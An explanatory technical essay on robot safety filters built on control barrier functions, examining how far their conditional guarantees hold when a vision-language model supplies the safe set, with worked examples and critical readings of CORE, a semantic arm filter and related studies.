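# Conditional safety guarantees when a fallible perception model supplies the safe set

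## What a barrier-function filter does and what it takes as given

A safety filter is a layer of software between a robot's motors and whatever decides how the robot should move, which may be a planner, a learned policy or a person with a joystick. The movement they request is called the nominal command. The filter lets that command through if it satisfies the stated constraints, and otherwise changes it as little as possible until it does. Many filters rely on a barrier function, a tool from control theory for proving that a machine that starts inside a given set of states will stay inside it. The proof gives a conditional guarantee that the robot will stay safe if certain premises hold, including that the set is the right one.

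For most of the method's history, engineers specified the safe set by hand. Roboticists have lately begun to get it from learned perception models, in particular vision-language models, which are neural networks that take an image and text as input and answer in text. Such a model can identify a hazard in a camera image, and other software turns its answer into a region for the robot to avoid. But vision-language models make mistakes, and no step in the safety proof would catch them. Judging how much of the guarantee still holds requires knowing what the filter computes and what it takes as given.

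### States, safe sets and barrier functions

The state of a robot, x, is the list of numbers that fixes how it will respond to any future commands. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use a small car on a race track as their running example. Its state has five entries (two for position, then heading, speed and turn rate), and its command u has two, a linear and an angular acceleration. Barrier-function filters usually assume that the command enters the equations of motion in a simple way:

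ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f(x) is the motion with a zero command, and g(x) describes how strongly the command u acts. Control theorists call such dynamics control-affine. f and g may be complicated functions of the state, but at any given state, doubling u doubles its contribution to ẋ.

The safe set S contains the states the robot is allowed to be in. A barrier function h assigns each state a number that is positive inside S, zero on its boundary and negative outside, so the value indicates how much margin remains. S is forward invariant if every motion that starts in S stays in S at all later times. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as safe with respect to a set if the set is forward invariant. This definition does not specify where the set comes from, and *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) describes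 the set only as "user-defined".

Some sets of acceptable states include states from which no controller can keep a robot inside the set. A car one centimetre from the wall at full speed may still meet every constraint, but it is about to violate one. A usable safe set S has to exclude such states. Wang and colleagues therefore separate the constraint set, which for their car means being on the track and within the speed limits, from a safe set inside it, where some sequence of commands always avoids the wall. Their computed safe set draws back from the track's edge as speed rises, because a faster car needs more distance to stop or turn away.

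### The condition and the quadratic program

The filter's job is to keep h from falling below zero. One crude method is to forbid h from ever decreasing, and several earlier formulations came down to that, as Ames and colleagues recount. It is far too strict, since a robot under such a rule could never approach anything. The condition now in general use, which Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed with car control in view, lets h fall but limits how fast:

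ḣ ≥ −α(h)

The function α is zero at zero and strictly increasing, so the robot may approach the edge quickly when it has plenty of room, only slowly when it has little, and not at all when it has none.

Suppose a robot drives straight at an obstacle 2 m away and the designer wants a margin of 0.5 m. Then h is the distance minus the margin, or 1.5 m. If the command is a speed and α(h) = h per second, the condition caps the closing speed at 1.5 m/s, so the filter cuts a nominal command of 2 m/s to 1.5 m/s. The cap falls to 0.5 m/s when the robot is 1 m from the obstacle, and to zero at 0.5 m. If the nominal command were 0.3 m/s, the filter would not change it until the robot was 0.8 m away. The designer could also choose α(h) = 2h per second, which protects the same margin but intervenes later. The cap at 2 m would then be 3 m/s, and the filter would leave the 2 m/s command unchanged until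 the robot was 1.5 m from the obstacle.

The condition prevents h from crossing zero. At the edge, h = 0 and so α(h) = 0, which reduces the condition to ḣ ≥ 0, meaning that h is not decreasing. The Japanese mathematician Nagumo proved in the 1940s that this requirement at the edge is both necessary and sufficient for invariance, provided that h has a non-zero slope there. The function h = x³ shows why the slope matters. Its slope is zero at x = 0, so its rate of change there is zero even when the state is leaving the safe set. Away from the edge, the condition limits how fast h can fall. With α(h) = h per second, the fastest permitted fall is exponential decay, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−t), with t in seconds, and h never reaches zero from a positive start. If the robot starts with 1.5 m of room, it still has at least 0.55 m after one second and 0.07 m after three.

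What remains is to find the action nearest to the nominal command, here u₀, that meets the condition. By the chain rule, ḣ is the slope of h multiplied by the motion of the state, so the filter solves, many times a second,

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² over u, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

This is a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance and the control-affine dynamics make the constraint linear in u. Computers solve such problems quickly, and with a single constraint and no limits on the command, the solution has a formula. Let a be the amount by which the nominal command satisfies the constraint, negative if the command violates it. If a is zero or more, the filter leaves the command unchanged. Otherwise it adds the smallest correction that brings a back to zero, in the direction that raises h. In the example, a = −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 m/s, so the filter reduces the forward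 speed by 0.5 m/s.

A filter can also leave the nominal command unchanged until the robot reaches the edge of S, then switch to an emergency controller. Wang and colleagues note that this interferes least in principle, but that the switching can make the motion erratic when the nominal controller keeps driving the robot towards the edge. The quadratic program intervenes earlier and more smoothly.

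### What the proof takes as given

The theorem behind the filter makes assumptions about the dynamics, the measured state, the starting point, whether the program can be solved, the execution speed, and h.

The functions f and g must describe the real machine. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) shows how badly things can go otherwise, using the system ẋ = −x + x²u and the task of keeping x at 2 or below. A zero command is enough, because x then shrinks by itself. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the command when x is 2, x grows without bound. The paper also presents a controller that keeps the system within a slightly larger set when disturbances are small. Designers can often get this kind of tolerance by adding a margin.

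The filter also requires a measurement of the robot's position. Kolathaya and Ames recall earlier trials that failed even though the theory was sound. Small sensing errors took a car over the limits of a narrow lane, and delays in sensing and actuation led to collisions between robots that were supposed to keep a set distance apart.

Forward invariance concerns motions that start in S. A robot that starts outside S gets a weaker guarantee. If the condition also applies where h is negative, it forces h to rise there, so a robot 0.3 m inside the margin of the example must back away at 0.3 m/s or more. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) uses this property to show that the method recovers from small disturbances. The robot has still been outside S before it recovers.

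Every state in S must also have an available command that satisfies the constraint. This holds by definition if h is a valid barrier function for the machine as built, including its motor limits. It can fail when a designer simply uses a distance as h, and Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, warn that conflicting safety and actuator constraints may leave the program without a solution. A related requirement, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) makes explicit, is that the command must affect ḣ directly. In the example it does, because the command is a speed. If the command were an acceleration, the current speed alone would determine ḣ, and no choice of command could change it. Such a robot might also be unable to stop in time. If it can brake at no more than 1 m/s², the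 limit that Wang and colleagues give their car, it needs 2 m to stop from 2 m/s and has only 1.5 m. Its barrier function therefore has to include speed as well as distance.

The proof requires the condition to hold at every instant, but real filters run in steps and hold each command until the next one. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, note that meeting the condition only at the sampling times "is not sufficient for safety". If the filter holds the 1.5 m/s command from the example for 1.2 seconds, the robot covers 1.8 m and ends up 0.3 m inside the margin, even though the command satisfied the condition when the filter issued it. They restore the guarantee by tightening the constraint by an amount that grows with the length of the step. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead allows a slightly expanded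 set, which stays invariant if the error from holding the command is small enough. Both corrections are small when the filter is fast. At 45 steps a second, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels about 3 cm between updates.

All these premises concern the machine and its computer, and engineers have established ways of testing them. The last premise is the barrier function, h. Wang and colleagues note that building a controller from a barrier function is straightforward, but that finding the function is much harder and has no universal recipe. They mean the mathematical difficulty of finding an h whose safe set the machine can stay inside. But h also encodes a judgement about which states are acceptable, and that judgement cannot be derived from the dynamics. In adaptive cruise control, one of the problems for which Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the method, the judgement was easy to supply.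 Engineers chose a minimum following distance, and a radar measured the gap to the car in front.

### From image to constraint

Safety constraints are harder to specify in a kitchen or a hospital corridor. Depth cameras and laser scanners measure surfaces, from which a robot can work out which space is occupied. That is enough to avoid collisions, but many hazards do not occupy space. A wet floor has the same shape as a dry one. The air above a laptop is empty, and a robot may carry a dry sponge through it but not a cup of water. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter for hazards like the one above the laptop. It notes that existing filters "assume that the safety constraints are given" and therefore often cover only geometric constraints. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) adds cases that are hard to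 express through the positions and shapes of objects: toppling something indirectly, destabilising a stack, and setting a heavy item on a fragile surface.

No designer could list every such hazard beforehand, and whether a listed hazard applies depends on the task and on what else is in the room. Vision-language models are attractive as a source of constraints because they encode a good deal of everyday knowledge about spills, fire and fragile things, and can apply it to scenes that nobody described to them in advance.

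Getting from a camera image to a barrier function takes several steps. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a navigation system in which each step is easy to see.

| Step | What it yields | With a wet-floor sign in view |
|---|---|---|
| Image | A picture with a measured distance for its pixels | A corridor with the sign standing in it |
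| Rule | A kind of object paired with a spatial relation | Keep out of the area around the sign |
| Segmented object | The pixels that belong to the object | The outline of the sign |
| Region | An area of the robot's workspace | A patch of floor around the sign |
| h | A number for every position of the robot | The distance left before the patch |

The vision-language model supplies only the rule, by choosing one of four relations (on, near, around or between) and attaching it to something it has recognised in the picture. A second network, which can find objects from their names, marks the pixels. If the relation is "around", the software enlarges the marked area. It then uses depth measurements to project the result onto a grid of the floor. The software keeps a count of the safe and unsafe points that fall into each cell, and a cell belongs to the safe set if its share of safe points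 reaches a threshold. The function h is the distance to the nearest edge of that set, negative outside it, and is used in the quadratic program described above.

Robot arms need a somewhat different rule, because the danger often depends on the relation between two objects. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026), the model identifies both objects and the relation to avoid, such as a cup above a laptop. The software then extends the laptop's measured surface upwards into a pillar of forbidden space. The controller steers the cup around the pillar without a barrier function, so the perception steps do not depend on the kind of filter used.

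Vision-language models can take seconds to answer, which is slow for control, so the navigation system in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) runs the model alongside the control loop instead of waiting for it. Between answers, a filter of this kind has to use the model's latest answer.

Such a chain produces the perceived safe set, Ŝ, as distinct from the true safe set, S. The quadratic program performs the same calculation whether the h it receives defines Ŝ or S.

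## What the guarantee says when the safe set is perceived

The theorem behind the filter holds for any set that a suitable function describes, so it applies to Ŝ, and its conclusion is then about Ŝ. Extending that conclusion to S takes another step, which control theory does not provide.

### The theorem and the missing step

Let ĥ be the function that the perception chain produces, so that Ŝ is the set of states where ĥ is zero or more. With ĥ in place of h, the theorem of Ames and colleagues has mostly the premises already described. The equations of motion and the measured state must be correct, the robot must start in Ŝ, and the slope of ĥ must not be zero anywhere on the edge of Ŝ. At every state in a region that includes Ŝ, some available command must satisfy the barrier condition, and the controller must always choose such a command. The theorem also requires that the slope of ĥ exist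 everywhere and change without jumps, and that the command be Lipschitz continuous, which means that it changes at most in proportion to the change in the state.

The conclusion is that x(t) lies in Ŝ at all later times t.

Lipschitz continuity ensures that the equations of motion have a solution, and *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (2023) also assumes that the solution exists for all time. The function ĥ must also stay fixed while the robot moves, but one built from live camera images changes. The state also has to be perceived, and *ATOM-CBF* (2025) points out that the controller has only an estimate of it.

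*Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes the controller as making the system "safe with respect to the set". Omitting the last five words causes little confusion when an engineer has measured the set, but they matter when a neural network has estimated it, because the robot's safety then depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

That condition is containment. If the robot stays in Ŝ, and Ŝ lies inside S, then the robot stays in S:

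x(t) ∈ Ŝ for all t ≥ 0, and Ŝ ⊆ S, therefore x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0

Containment means that every state the filter permits is safe. *SafeSpace* (2026) applies the same test to sets that engineers compute, which must lie inside the constraint set. In that case, the designer has written down the constraint set and can check containment before the machine runs. A robot with a perceived set cannot make that check because it would need to know S, and if it knew S, it would not need Ŝ.

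Full containment is sufficient for safety but slightly stronger than necessary. Suppose R is the set of states that the robot can reach from its starting point, under the filter, during the task. The theorem guarantees that R lies inside Ŝ, and the robot is safe on every possible run exactly when R also lies inside S. For example, a hazard that the model misses in a locked room does not endanger a robot in the corridor outside. But designers can seldom count on R being small, because R depends on the nominal command and a filter is meant to work for any nominal command.

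Containment requires h ≥ 0 wherever ĥ ≥ 0, so only the signs of the two functions matter. A two-metre error in ĥ does not affect safety in the middle of an empty hall, but an error of a few centimetres at the edge of a stairwell can let the robot fall. S can also be protected by bounding the errors. *Learning Barrier Functions with Memory for Robust Safe Navigation* (2020) proves that S itself stays invariant under a suitably tightened condition, given bounds on the error in ĥ and in its slope that improve towards the edge. Such bounds are plausible for a blurred outline but much harder to obtain for a hazard that the model failed to detect.

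### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose a robot divides a corridor 10 m long and 2 m wide into 500 squares with 0.2 m sides, the resolution that CORE uses. A wet patch in the middle, 1.2 m long and 0.8 m wide, covers 24 squares. One perception model misses the patch. Another finds it but also marks the ring of 24 squares around it as wet. Each model labels 476 squares correctly and scores 95.2%.

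With the first map, the filter lets the robot drive through the water without violating its constraint. With the second, the robot stays dry but may not reach the other end, because the enlarged patch leaves only 0.4 m on either side and the robot is half a metre wide. The real patch leaves 0.6 m, which is enough for it to pass.

Averaging over viewpoints hides the same problem, and there is experimental evidence of this. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) had a four-legged robot cross a room full of chairs, using a network that predicts boxes around the chairs. They required the real chairs to lie inside the predicted boxes, which is the containment condition stated for the hazard instead of the safe set. To meet it, they enlarged the boxes, and they compared two ways of choosing the enlargement, both based on sample rooms with known furniture. Their own method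 looked for an enlargement that would cover the chairs from every sampled viewpoint in all but a chosen share of rooms. The alternative limited the error rate averaged over rooms and viewpoints.

For a target of 85% safe runs, the first method gave a value of 0.73 m and the second 0.02 m. In 30 physical layouts, the robot was safe in 90% of trials with the first method. With the second, the system mistook occupied space for free space in every trial, and the robot hit a chair in half of them. In simulation, the averaged method made such mistakes more often than permitted at every level the team tried.

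The average fails partly because the robot does not sample viewpoints at random. Its planner chooses where to go based partly on what the perception system has marked as free, so the robot reaches places that the average hardly represents. A single error can also persist, because this system never relabels ground it has marked as free, even when later views are correct. These trials used a planner and stationary obstacles, without a barrier function, but a barrier-function filter that receives the same map is exposed to the same errors.

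### Missed hazards and ghost hazards

A missed hazard adds states outside S to Ŝ, so Ŝ is no longer contained in S. A ghost hazard, which exists only in the robot's map, shrinks Ŝ. A hazard mapped in the wrong place does both, adding dangerous states to Ŝ and removing safe ones.

The filter gives no sign of a problem when its safe set fails to account for a hazard. Ravichandran and colleagues showed this by comparing CORE with three other systems, in 60 simulated runs each, and sorting the failures by cause. They distinguished failures caused by a wrong or misplaced rule from failures of the filter to enforce a correct region. None of the four systems had an enforcement failure. Yet one of them, which avoided only physical obstacles, failed all 30 runs in which the nominal command led towards a danger such as an area closed off by traffic cones. Its filter enforced the safe set in every run,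 but that set did not exclude the danger. CORE prevented the violation in 28 of the 30.

Ghost hazards, perceived obstacles that do not exist, mostly keep a robot from completing safe tasks. This happened in CORE's simulations, where noise in the depth measurements added such obstacles. CORE completed 29 of 30 safe runs in simulation and 13 of 15 on a real robot, a Boston Dynamics Spot, where errors in locating things were more common.

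Shrinking Ŝ can never break containment, since any part of a set inside S is also inside S. But a ghost hazard, which shrinks Ŝ, can violate the theorem's premise that the robot starts inside Ŝ. If the hazard appears where the robot is standing, the robot is now outside Ŝ, and the filter commands it to move, possibly into the path of someone walking behind it. Ravichandran and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no update reclassifies the robot's current position as unsafe. A ghost hazard can also block the only way out of a real danger, or stop a robot in a doorway that people need to use. Operators may well switch off a filter that keeps stopping the robot unnecessarily.

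For most tasks, several ghost hazards are still better than one missed hazard, and a designer can tune a perception system accordingly.

### A semantic safety filter on a real arm

In a 2025 paper in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*, Brunke and colleagues describe a filter for hazards like water above a laptop. The filter is a good test of this reading because its experiments produced a perfect score. The system first builds a three-dimensional map of a tabletop from 50 to 200 images, segments the objects and gives each the closest-fitting name from a list of 200 categories. A language model, GPT-4o, then receives the names, the object in the gripper and a short description of the scene, but no images. A user can write the description, or a vision-language model can infer it from images. The system asks GPT-4o about one object and one spatial relation at a time, repeats each question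 several times and takes the majority answer.

The answers yield three types of constraint. Each spatial constraint forbids one of 12 relations between the held object and another object, such as a candle being under a balloon. Behavioural constraints call for caution near an object, which the filter implements with a smaller α, for example h²/4 instead of h². Pose constraints are meant to keep a cup upright, but the filter penalises rotation rather than forbidding it.

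Only the spatial constraints give Ŝ its shape, and an error in the level of caution leaves the region as it was. For each forbidden relation the system fits a superquadric, a surface whose formula covers ellipsoids, boxes with rounded edges and shapes in between. With x, y and z measured from its centre, the formula is

g(x, y, z) = (|x/a₁|^(2/ε₂) + |y/a₂|^(2/ε₂))^(ε₂/ε₁) + |z/a₃|^(2/ε₁)

The lengths a₁, a₂ and a₃ set the surface's size, and the exponents ε₁ and ε₂ set its shape, which is an ellipsoid when both are 1 and approaches a box as they approach zero. The function g is less than 1 inside the surface and more than 1 outside, so ĥ = g − 1 is negative exactly where the held object must not go. For the relation "above", the software copies the laptop's measured points to a height beyond the arm's reach and fits the surface to both sets of points, which produces a tall column over the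 laptop.

Brunke and colleagues had people steer the arm by remote control, with no filter, with a filter for collisions and joint limits only, and with the full semantic filter. For each method, they recorded 40 trajectories, five for each of eight combinations of scene and held object, and measured the share of time steps in which the arm violated any constraint.

| Objects on the table | Held object | No filter | Geometric filter | Semantic filter |
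|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | None | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Cup of water | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Lit candle | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

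The geometric filter left violations in five of the eight combinations. These must have been violations of semantic constraints, since the filter enforced all the others. In those five combinations, the arm violated constraints in 49% to 70% of time steps without a filter and in 31% to 65% with the geometric filter. The semantic filter reduced every figure to zero. For the cup of water near the balloons, the geometric filter alone reduced violations from 28% of time steps to zero, so this case provides no evidence about semantic constraints.

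The zeros are counts of violations of the sets that the system itself built. The semantic regions came from GPT-4o's answers and the fitted superquadrics, and the collision regions came from the same map. The experiment therefore tested whether the arm stayed in Ŝ. This was worth testing because a real arm with seven joints was following erratic human commands and the filter had to satisfy many constraints at once. Neither the time between updates nor imperfect tracking of the commands carried the arm over a boundary.

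The experiment could not detect a failure of containment. If GPT-4o had failed to name the laptop as a hazard for the cup, the filter would have let the cup pass over the keyboard, and the entry would still have been 0%. The experiment would also have missed an error in location. Suppose the correct column above a laptop has a half-width of 0.18 m, and the fitted column is the same size but 6 cm too far to the left. If the shape is an ellipsoid and the cup is level with its centre, a cup 20 cm to the right of the fitted centre has g = (0.20/0.18)² = 1.23. This gives ĥ = 0.23, so the software records no violation even though the cup is above the laptop, 14 cm from the true centre.

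The figures for the unfiltered arm depend on the same sets. Where the language model classified harmless movements as unsafe, those movements counted as violations, which makes the filter's advantage look larger than it was.

Two further experiments also measured safety by the filter's own barrier values. In a real kitchen, the team applied the filter to learned policies in five tasks, including putting a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove. In a user study, people steering a bottle had no violations with the filter on and were in violation 5% of the time without it. They also completed 132 tasks an hour with the filter, compared with 120 without it, so ghost hazards did not noticeably slow this task.

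### How often the rules were right

Brunke and colleagues compared only the language model's rules with an outside standard, a benchmark they drew up of just over 50 constraints that they considered correct. They measured what share of these constraints GPT-4o found (recall) and what share of its proposals were on the list (precision). Asking for all constraints in one prompt gave 78% recall and 29% precision. Asking about one pair at a time raised recall to 99% and precision to 60%.

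These errors are mostly on the safer side, because the model missed almost no constraints but proposed about two unnecessary ones, which shrink Ŝ, for every three correct ones. But the benchmark is small, and even a perfect score on 50 independent cases would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of almost 6%. The team also adjusted the prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on their validation data, and they report no separate score for constraints that weren't used in that tuning, so recall in an unfamiliar kitchen is probably lower.

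Recall is also an average, whereas containment requires the system to find every relevant constraint in the scene. If a scene calls for ten constraints and the system finds each independently with 99% probability, it finds all ten only about 90% of the time. The benchmark did not test the object names or the fitted shapes, so a correct rule can still have the wrong region. The system may also locate every object correctly but apply the wrong rule.

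Brunke and colleagues conclude that their work is, to their knowledge, the first to combine semantics and robot control "with formal safety guarantees". Those guarantees concern Ŝ. If the theorem's premises hold, the gripper stays out of the regions the system has constructed. This prevents the spills and fires in question if those regions cover every place where they could occur. Brunke and colleagues are more exact when they report their results, where they claim success for "any semantic constraints generated by our synthesis module". Later authors have not always kept this qualification. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which presents another filter for learned robot policies, describes the purpose of the system as "to ensure safe execution".

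### Later systems

Later work has changed the source of the safe set. In *From Words to Safety* (2025), a person states a rule, such as to avoid the swimming pool, and the software has to find the pool. A person who knows the place may be less likely to overlook a hazard, but has to think of it in advance.

The navigation system in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* lets its vision-language model adjust only how cautiously the robot approaches obstacles. With the geometry held fixed, the robot stayed 0.405 m further from a person than from a harmless object. A wrong answer from the model changes that distance but not Ŝ, so containment depends on the geometric measurements. The model therefore cannot exclude a wet floor, or any other danger that looks like free space, from Ŝ.

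*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* evaluates eleven vision-language models as failure functions, which judge whether a state of the robot and its surroundings counts as a failure. This tests whether the boundary itself is correct, which counting violations of the model's own boundary cannot do.

Ravichandran and colleagues go furthest towards including missed hazards in the guarantee. They use a function m for the probability of detecting an unsafe region in one new observation, given where the region lies relative to the robot. Successive observations are not independent, because a hazard that is hard to see in one image is usually hard to see in the next. A model that detects a region 80% of the time is therefore likely to miss it five times in a row more often than the 0.03% (0.2⁵) that independence would imply. To allow for this, the method uses a pessimistic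 m and reserves part of the permitted risk for situations where the model is completely unreliable. The resulting theorem limits the probability that the robot ever leaves S, the true safe set, to a chosen value δ.

For CORE, the authors calibrated m on results from 100 images and obtained δ = 0.1, a third of which they reserved for those worst situations. At least 90% of trajectories should therefore be safe. In simulation, 28 of 30 hazardous runs succeeded, which is consistent with that bound, although the 30 runs repeated only six different tasks. The bound holds only if m is not too optimistic, as the authors acknowledge. It also rests on an average error rate, so the robot cannot use it to determine whether the image it has just taken is one of the hard ones.

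## The right rule and the right location

A perceived safe set can be wrong because the robot follows the wrong rule or because it applies the right rule in the wrong place. Specification validity means that the filter enforces the rule that safety requires in the situation. Perception accuracy means that the software has detected and correctly located the objects and regions the rule refers to. An engineer can check accuracy by measuring, for instance, the distance to a wet-floor sign and comparing it with the robot's map. Deciding whether the robot ought to keep away from the sign requires a norm, such as a hospital's cleaning policy, or a hazard analysis (a systematic study of how a machine could cause harm where it works), because no measurement can settle that question.

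| Rule | Location | What happens near a wet-floor sign |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The robot keeps out of a patch of floor that covers the water |
| Right | Wrong | The robot keeps out of a patch half a metre to the left and drives through the water |
| Wrong | Right | The map shows the sign to the centimetre, but the only rule is not to hit things, so the robot steers round the sign and through the water |
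| Wrong | Wrong | The only rule is not to hit things and the sign is in the wrong place on the map, so the robot knocks it over and drives through the water |

In three of the four cases the robot ends up in the water, and an engineer cannot tell from that outcome alone what to repair. A better depth camera would help in the second case but would make no difference in the third.

The reason is easy to write down. Let K be the rules that safety requires in a scene, and Uₖ the region that rule k really forbids. The software works from its own list of rules, K̂, and marks a region Ûₖ for each. If X is the set of all states, then

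S = X ∖ ⋃ Uₖ, over all k in K

Ŝ = X ∖ ⋃ Ûₖ, over all k in K̂

where ∖ means "without". Ŝ lies inside S exactly when the marked regions together cover the forbidden ones. Better detection brings each Ûₖ closer to the right region, but only for rules that are already on the list. If K̂ lacks the wet-floor rule, the wet patch stays in Ŝ however good the camera is, unless the region of some other rule happens to cover it. A rule to stay a metre from the walls would keep the robot out of a puddle by the skirting board, for example, but not out of the next one, in the middle of the corridor.

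K̂ can also contain rules that K does not. If a cleaner leaves a folded wet-floor sign against the wall of a dry corridor, a rule to keep away from such signs creates a ghost hazard, even though the software locates the sign perfectly.

### How CORE turns rules into regions

CORE, the navigation system of Ravichandran and colleagues, is useful for studying this distinction because it uses separate components to choose the rules and to find where they apply. A vision-language model writes the rules as predicates, each with one of four operators (ON, NEAR, AROUND and BETWEEN), and labels each one safe or unsafe.

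ON(floor) selects every floor pixel, and the prompt reserves it for surfaces meant for travel. Despite its name, NEAR(table) selects the pixels of the table itself, and it is meant for solid objects that the robot might hit. AROUND(wet_floor_sign) selects the sign and a band of pixels around it. The prompt specifies it for objects with dangerous surroundings and for people, whom a robot should not approach too closely. BETWEEN(cone) selects the smallest convex shape that contains all the cones, and it is meant for objects lined up to close off an area.

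The software then combines the selected pixels into a safe set in the image:

safe pixels = (union of the safe predicates) ∖ (union of the unsafe predicates)

Where a safe predicate and an unsafe predicate overlap, the unsafe one takes precedence. A pixel that no predicate selects also counts as unsafe, so the robot may not enter a surface missing from the model's output. This default does not protect against a danger on a surface that the model has labeled safe. For example, ON(floor) selects the whole floor as safe, wet or dry, unless AROUND(wet_floor_sign) removes part of it.

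The software sets the size of the excluded region by convention, widening the sign's outline with a 50-pixel kernel that adds about 25 pixels on each side. With the simulated camera's focal length of 275 pixels, that margin is 0.27 m at a distance of 3 m and 0.64 m at 7 m, the nearest and furthest distances from which CORE keeps measurements. Neither margin depends on how far the water has spread. A sign warns of a hazard without showing its size, so the region can be too small even when the rule is right and the sign is outlined perfectly.

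In the floor grid, a cell belongs to Ŝ if at least half of the points that have fallen into it are labeled safe. Suppose the model misses the sign in three images and then starts to find it, and every image adds the same number of points to a cell beside the sign. After three correct images, exactly half of the cell's points are labeled safe, so the cell stays in Ŝ. The fourth correct image lowers the safe share to three in seven and removes the cell from Ŝ.

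### Where CORE's failures came from

CORE's 60 simulated runs covered twelve tasks, with five runs per task, in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In six tasks, the nominal command led the robot towards a violation: past a line of cones, within a metre of a working forklift, into the area marked by a wet-floor sign, too close to a person, over a kerb, or across a lawn. The three other versions in the table used the same controller, and the percentages are out of all 60 runs.

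| Version | Who supplied the rules | Success | Wrong rule | Wrong location | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The researchers, who knew the scene | 98.3% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| CORE | A vision-language model, from camera images | 95.0% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| No context | A language model, before the run | 55.0% | 43.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Geometric | Nobody, apart from obstacle avoidance | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |

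(For the geometric version the published table gives 100% for wrong rules, which must be a share of its failures, since half of its runs succeeded.)

The "no context" version is the most direct test of whether detection can make up for a missing rule. It differed from CORE only in where its rules came from, and each had one location failure, but it prevented only 5 of the 30 violations, while CORE prevented 28. Its language model had the same instructions as CORE's vision-language model but no view of the scene, so it wrote generic rules, such as avoiding any "hazard indicator", which worked only for obvious cases like prominent signs. Perfect grounding could have fixed only one of its 27 failed runs.

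Rules fixed beforehand can work, since the oracle's rules were fixed beforehand and it did best of all. The difference between 55.0% and 98.3% comes from knowledge of the place, and a site manager with a list of local hazards would probably come much closer to the oracle than the language model did. The oracle's rules are right only by the standard of the people who designed the tasks, who counted crossing a lawn as a violation. A robot that delivers parcels in a park might reasonably follow a different norm.

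The cause of one of CORE's two rule failures is hard to determine. The failure occurred in one of the five hospital runs with a wet-floor sign. The sign was visible in the image, but the model's answer listed only the floor, a bin and a table. The answer marked AROUND as unnecessary because there were "no hazards or social entities". Under the formula for safe pixels, a robot with these rules would still avoid the sign, because the sign is not floor, but it could drive over the wet area beside it.

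Ravichandran and colleagues count this as a failure of context, meaning the wrong rules. It looks to me more like a failure of perception

The same model produced the right rule in the other four runs of the task, so it evidently knew the norm and missed the sign in the fifth. A vision-language model reads the picture and chooses the rules in a single step, so a missing rule can come from a failure in either. One way to tell which is to describe the same scene to the model in words, including the sign. If the model then produces the rule, the fault was in detection. CORE classifies an overlooked object as a wrong rule if the vision-language model missed it, and as a wrong location if the segmentation network did.

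On the Spot robot, where location was the larger problem, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 runs (86.6%). In one failure, the model set an overly strict rule that blocked a safe route. The other three came from misplaced constraints and misdetected objects. The published failure rates, 3.9% for context (the wrong rule) and 9.0% for grounding (the wrong location), don't match whole numbers of runs but roughly fit this split. Four failures are too few to establish a ratio, but it is plausible that grounding errors are more common, because Spot's depth readings were noisy and sparse and the team had to fill the gaps with estimates from another neural network.

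A further test covered only the choice of rules. On 100 images from the experimental set-up, Gemma 3 27B, the model that CORE uses, had a success rate of 91% on safe predicates and 85% on unsafe ones. The 12-billion-parameter version reached 83% and 67%. Llava 34B, though larger than both, reached only 49% and 56%.

The prompt also affected the scores. When the team removed its explanation of when each operator applies, the score on unsafe predicates fell from 85% to 80%. When they stopped asking for a written justification with the answer, the score on safe predicates fell from 91% to 61%. The full prompt states that all solid objects are collision risks, that people need a buffer, and that objects in a line can block the way, but it names no particular hazards. CORE's designers therefore supply the general norms and the model works out which apply to the scene, so a review of the system's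 validity has to cover both the prompt and the model.

### Rules from a user and rules from a model

A designer can also let a person on the spot choose the rule. In *From Words to Safety*, GPT-4o converts a spoken or written instruction into a form with five fields: the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, and limits on speed and turn rate. In a test of 12 instructions, each converted five times, it produced a correct form in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight, so no attempt produced a wrong rule. In simulation with noise-free sensors, the robot followed the instruction in every run for four of the six types of constraint and in 93% of runs for the other two, which included speed limits.

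Some of these instructions are incomplete. "Be extra careful near stairs" gives no distance or speed, and "Fruits can fall from the trees" does not specify what the robot should do. GPT-4o has to choose the numbers, so it decides part of the rule. The robot never violated the resulting constraints, but it reached its goal in only 60% of these runs.

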